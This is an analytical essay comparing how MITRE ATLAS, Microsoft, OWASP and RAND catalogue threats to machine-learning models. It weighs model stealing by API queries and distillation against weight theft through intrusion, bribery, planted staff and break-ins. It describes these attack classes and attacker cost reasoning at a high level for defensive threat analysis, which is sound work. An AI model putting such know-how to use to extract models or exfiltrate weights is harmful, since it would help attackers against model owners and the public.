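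The matrix was for security analysts at ordinary organisations. Microsoft announced it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which described a survey of 28 businesses. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Microsoft had spoken to large and small companies, governments and non-profits.

Microsoft also reported that attackers stole models to prepare "more insidious model evasion", which means finding inputs that the real model will get wrong. An attacker with this aim needs only a good imitation to practise on. Breaking into the owner's network to steal the original would be more trouble and might not improve the result much. Microsoft's account is the clearest explanation in the founding documents of why imitation mattered so much to their authors.

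The primer that came with the matrix, *Adversarial Machine Learning 101*, starts from a model behind an API, which it describes as the most common way to deploy a model. The attacker sends queries and sees the answers, but has no direct access to the training data and doesn't know the algorithm or the source code. Two of the primer's attack scenarios involve other kinds of access. In one, the attacker controls some of the training data. In the other, the model is on a phone or another device, and the attacker may be able to reverse engineer it. The primer's table of attacks covers ordinary hacking in one short row.

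Microsoft's guide for rating the severity of machine-learning flaws defines model stealing as recreating a model "by legitimately querying it". This definition excludes copying the weight file. The guide's first method is equation solving, which Tramèr and colleagues used in 2016 to recover logistic regressions. For such small models, queries could be both the cheapest attack and a nearly perfect one. Nobody has shown this for a large language model, but the definition dates from work on small models.

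Security testers also had a practical use for imitation models. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial ML*, Pearce (2021) advised people who attack models to train and store their own for "transferability", which means that an input that fools one model often fools a similar one.

The matrix itself, however, was more balanced than this background suggests. In the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the entry on stealing a model through an API and the entry called Insecure Storage, which covers attackers who take proprietary models from badly protected storage, each have two sentences. The first has 16 words and the second has 33. Queries did appear in more places, since the matrix lists model stealing under two tactics and has a further entry on replicating a model through its API. But a reader in 2020 would have found very little about either method, and at least as much about stealing a stored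 model as about imitating one.

In the current edition of ATLAS, Extract AI Model has five sentences, while Exfiltration via Cyber Means has one sentence and a reference to ATT&CK. Most of the imbalance therefore developed after 2020. The matrix's origin explains its initial focus on queries, but not why MITRE later wrote so much less about stored models.

### What MITRE leaves to ATT&CK

The reference to ATT&CK suggests a reason. The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* used orange for techniques specific to machine learning and white for those that came directly from ATT&CK and also work against other systems. Microsoft said it followed ATT&CK's structure so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new framework. Those analysts already know where to look up ordinary intrusion, so MITRE has little reason to describe it again in ATLAS.

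RAND's catalog lists some ordinary intrusion methods because its readers included policymakers who couldn't be expected to know ATT&CK. RAND acknowledged that most security experts would find a majority of its vectors familiar, and said it had included the more "mundane" ones to introduce them to other readers.

The division of labour has become less strict over time. The 2020 matrix had seven tactics and ATLAS now has 16. According to MITRE's list of tactics, seven of the nine additions have counterparts in ATT&CK. These seven include Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, added in October 2023, and Command and Control, added in April 2024. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are the only ATLAS tactics without a counterpart. MITRE therefore probably did not want to leave all ordinary intrusion to ATT&CK.

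Even a strict division would help only if ATT&CK covered everything ATLAS leaves out, and it probably doesn't cover bribery, coercion or break-ins. The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* explains that ATT&CK Enterprise is generally about the corporate network, including workstations, servers, user directories and cloud systems. Bribing an engineer or forcing a door happens outside that network.

The two closest techniques that the matrix took from ATT&CK are both ways of getting into computer systems. In Phishing, the attacker deceives an employee with a message. In Trusted Relationship, the attacker uses a supplier's account to enter the network, rather than its keys to enter the building, even if the supplier maintains the building's air conditioning, lifts or physical security.

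ATT&CK is still useful once a bribed employee starts to act. It can describe how the employee searches for files and sends them out, and individual techniques may cover some physical steps, such as plugging in a device. It is less likely to help a company decide whom to vet or recognise that someone is pressuring an employee.

Judging roughly by RAND's categories, the division of labour could explain why ATLAS is brief about almost half of RAND's 38 vectors. The four categories of ordinary digital attack and the one for supply chains contain 18 vectors, most of which are the kind of intrusion that ATT&CK covers. The division of labour doesn't explain the 12 vectors under physical access and human intelligence, which make up nearly a third of the list.

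It explains less about OWASP. OWASP has a separate list for web applications, and the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* refers readers to it for the most common web vulnerabilities. In 2023, OWASP could have left break-ins to that list, but it included one in its entry on model theft.

### The harm and the attacker

The harm RAND had in mind helps explain the 12 vectors for physical access and human intelligence. RAND said that future models could affect national security, so it considered high-priority operations by states, which discussions about commercial companies often leave out. It warned that an attacker who has the weights can easily abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". In their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen weight file is useful immediately, without further research.

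MITRE describes the harm from stolen intellectual property as a loss to the owner, which an imitation can cause just as a copy can. A publisher concerned with lost revenue therefore has good reason to focus on queries, which anyone with an account can send.

The harm also affects which attackers are worth considering. If a theft would be worth *V* to the attacker and has a probability *p* of succeeding, it makes economic sense only if it costs less than *pV*. As an invented example, suppose *p* is 10 percent. A competitor that could earn $20 million from a stolen model should spend no more than $2 million on the attempt, while a state that valued the same model at $5 billion could justify spending $500 million. That is within the budget of RAND's strongest class of attacker, and it would pay for planted employees and specialised equipment that few competitors could afford.

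RAND also warned against judging a state's costs by the full price of an attack, because a state that attacks many targets can reuse its tools. If it spent $500,000 to develop a way into a web browser and used it in 20 operations, that way in would cost $25,000 per operation. Methods that look too expensive for a single theft may therefore be realistic for a state.

This explains the armed break-ins, planted job applicants and large stocks of undisclosed software flaws in RAND's catalog well. It doesn't fully explain why RAND gave queries so little space, since a distilled model could also be dangerous if the imitator extracted the right capabilities. Concern for the public also wasn't the only thing that set the catalog's limits, because RAND left out the misuse of legitimate APIs, even though a customer could harm the public that way without stealing anything.

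OWASP's 2023 entry on model theft is a partial exception to the pattern, because it covered direct theft even though nearly all the harms it listed were commercial. Concern about lost revenue makes state operations and physical attacks a lower priority, but it doesn't rule out covering break-ins and leaks.

### What each publisher accepts as evidence

The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* came with the rule that "Only known bad is listed". ATLAS now also includes techniques that have worked only in research, which it labels Feasible, while RAND includes some vectors on expert testimony. This difference can't explain much of why the lists have different centres. RAND relied on testimony for only a small number of advanced methods, and reported that attackers had used the vast majority of its vectors in the real world.

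The rules may matter more indirectly. Researchers can attack a commercial API for a few dollars, with the owner's permission, and publish the results, but they can't bribe an engineer or threaten the engineer's family for a paper. So a catalog that draws on published demonstrations will tend to collect evidence about attacks through queries, even if spies prefer to work through staff. Neither MITRE nor OWASP gives this as a reason for its emphasis.

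### Whether the contrast is overstated

All five explanations assume a real difference between the two kinds of list, but the documents contain a good deal of evidence against it. In 2023, OWASP mentioned a break-in, a disgruntled employee and physical theft alongside theft through queries, and four of its nine countermeasures protected the place where a company keeps its models. RAND defined its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, and listed both weight recovery and distillation. The matrix that became ATLAS had an entry on insecure storage from the start, and MITRE has since added much more about intrusion.

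This objection is strongest against a contrast with OWASP. Even so, the amount of detail varies within OWASP's entry. Of its six examples of theft in 2023, the break-in and the employee together take up 40 words, while the three forms of distillation take up about 240. Part of the difference comes from warnings that an imitation may be incomplete, so not all the extra words make the attack sound more serious. But a reader would learn roughly how to distil a model and almost nothing about how an intruder reaches the repository. The contrast disappears for countermeasures, and OWASP's draft machine-learning list reverses it, because the definition of theft there covers only access to the parameters.

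RAND's short treatment of queries is also weaker evidence of a lack of interest than it may seem. Its experts were very uncertain about the AI-specific vectors, and RAND called for more research on them. RAND may have written little about weight recovery and distillation partly because it could say little about them with confidence in 2024.

Most of the contrast between ATLAS and RAND remains. MITRE's additions have narrowed it for attacks over a network, but not for attacks through people and buildings. RAND devotes 12 vectors to those attacks, while ATLAS has almost nothing on them.
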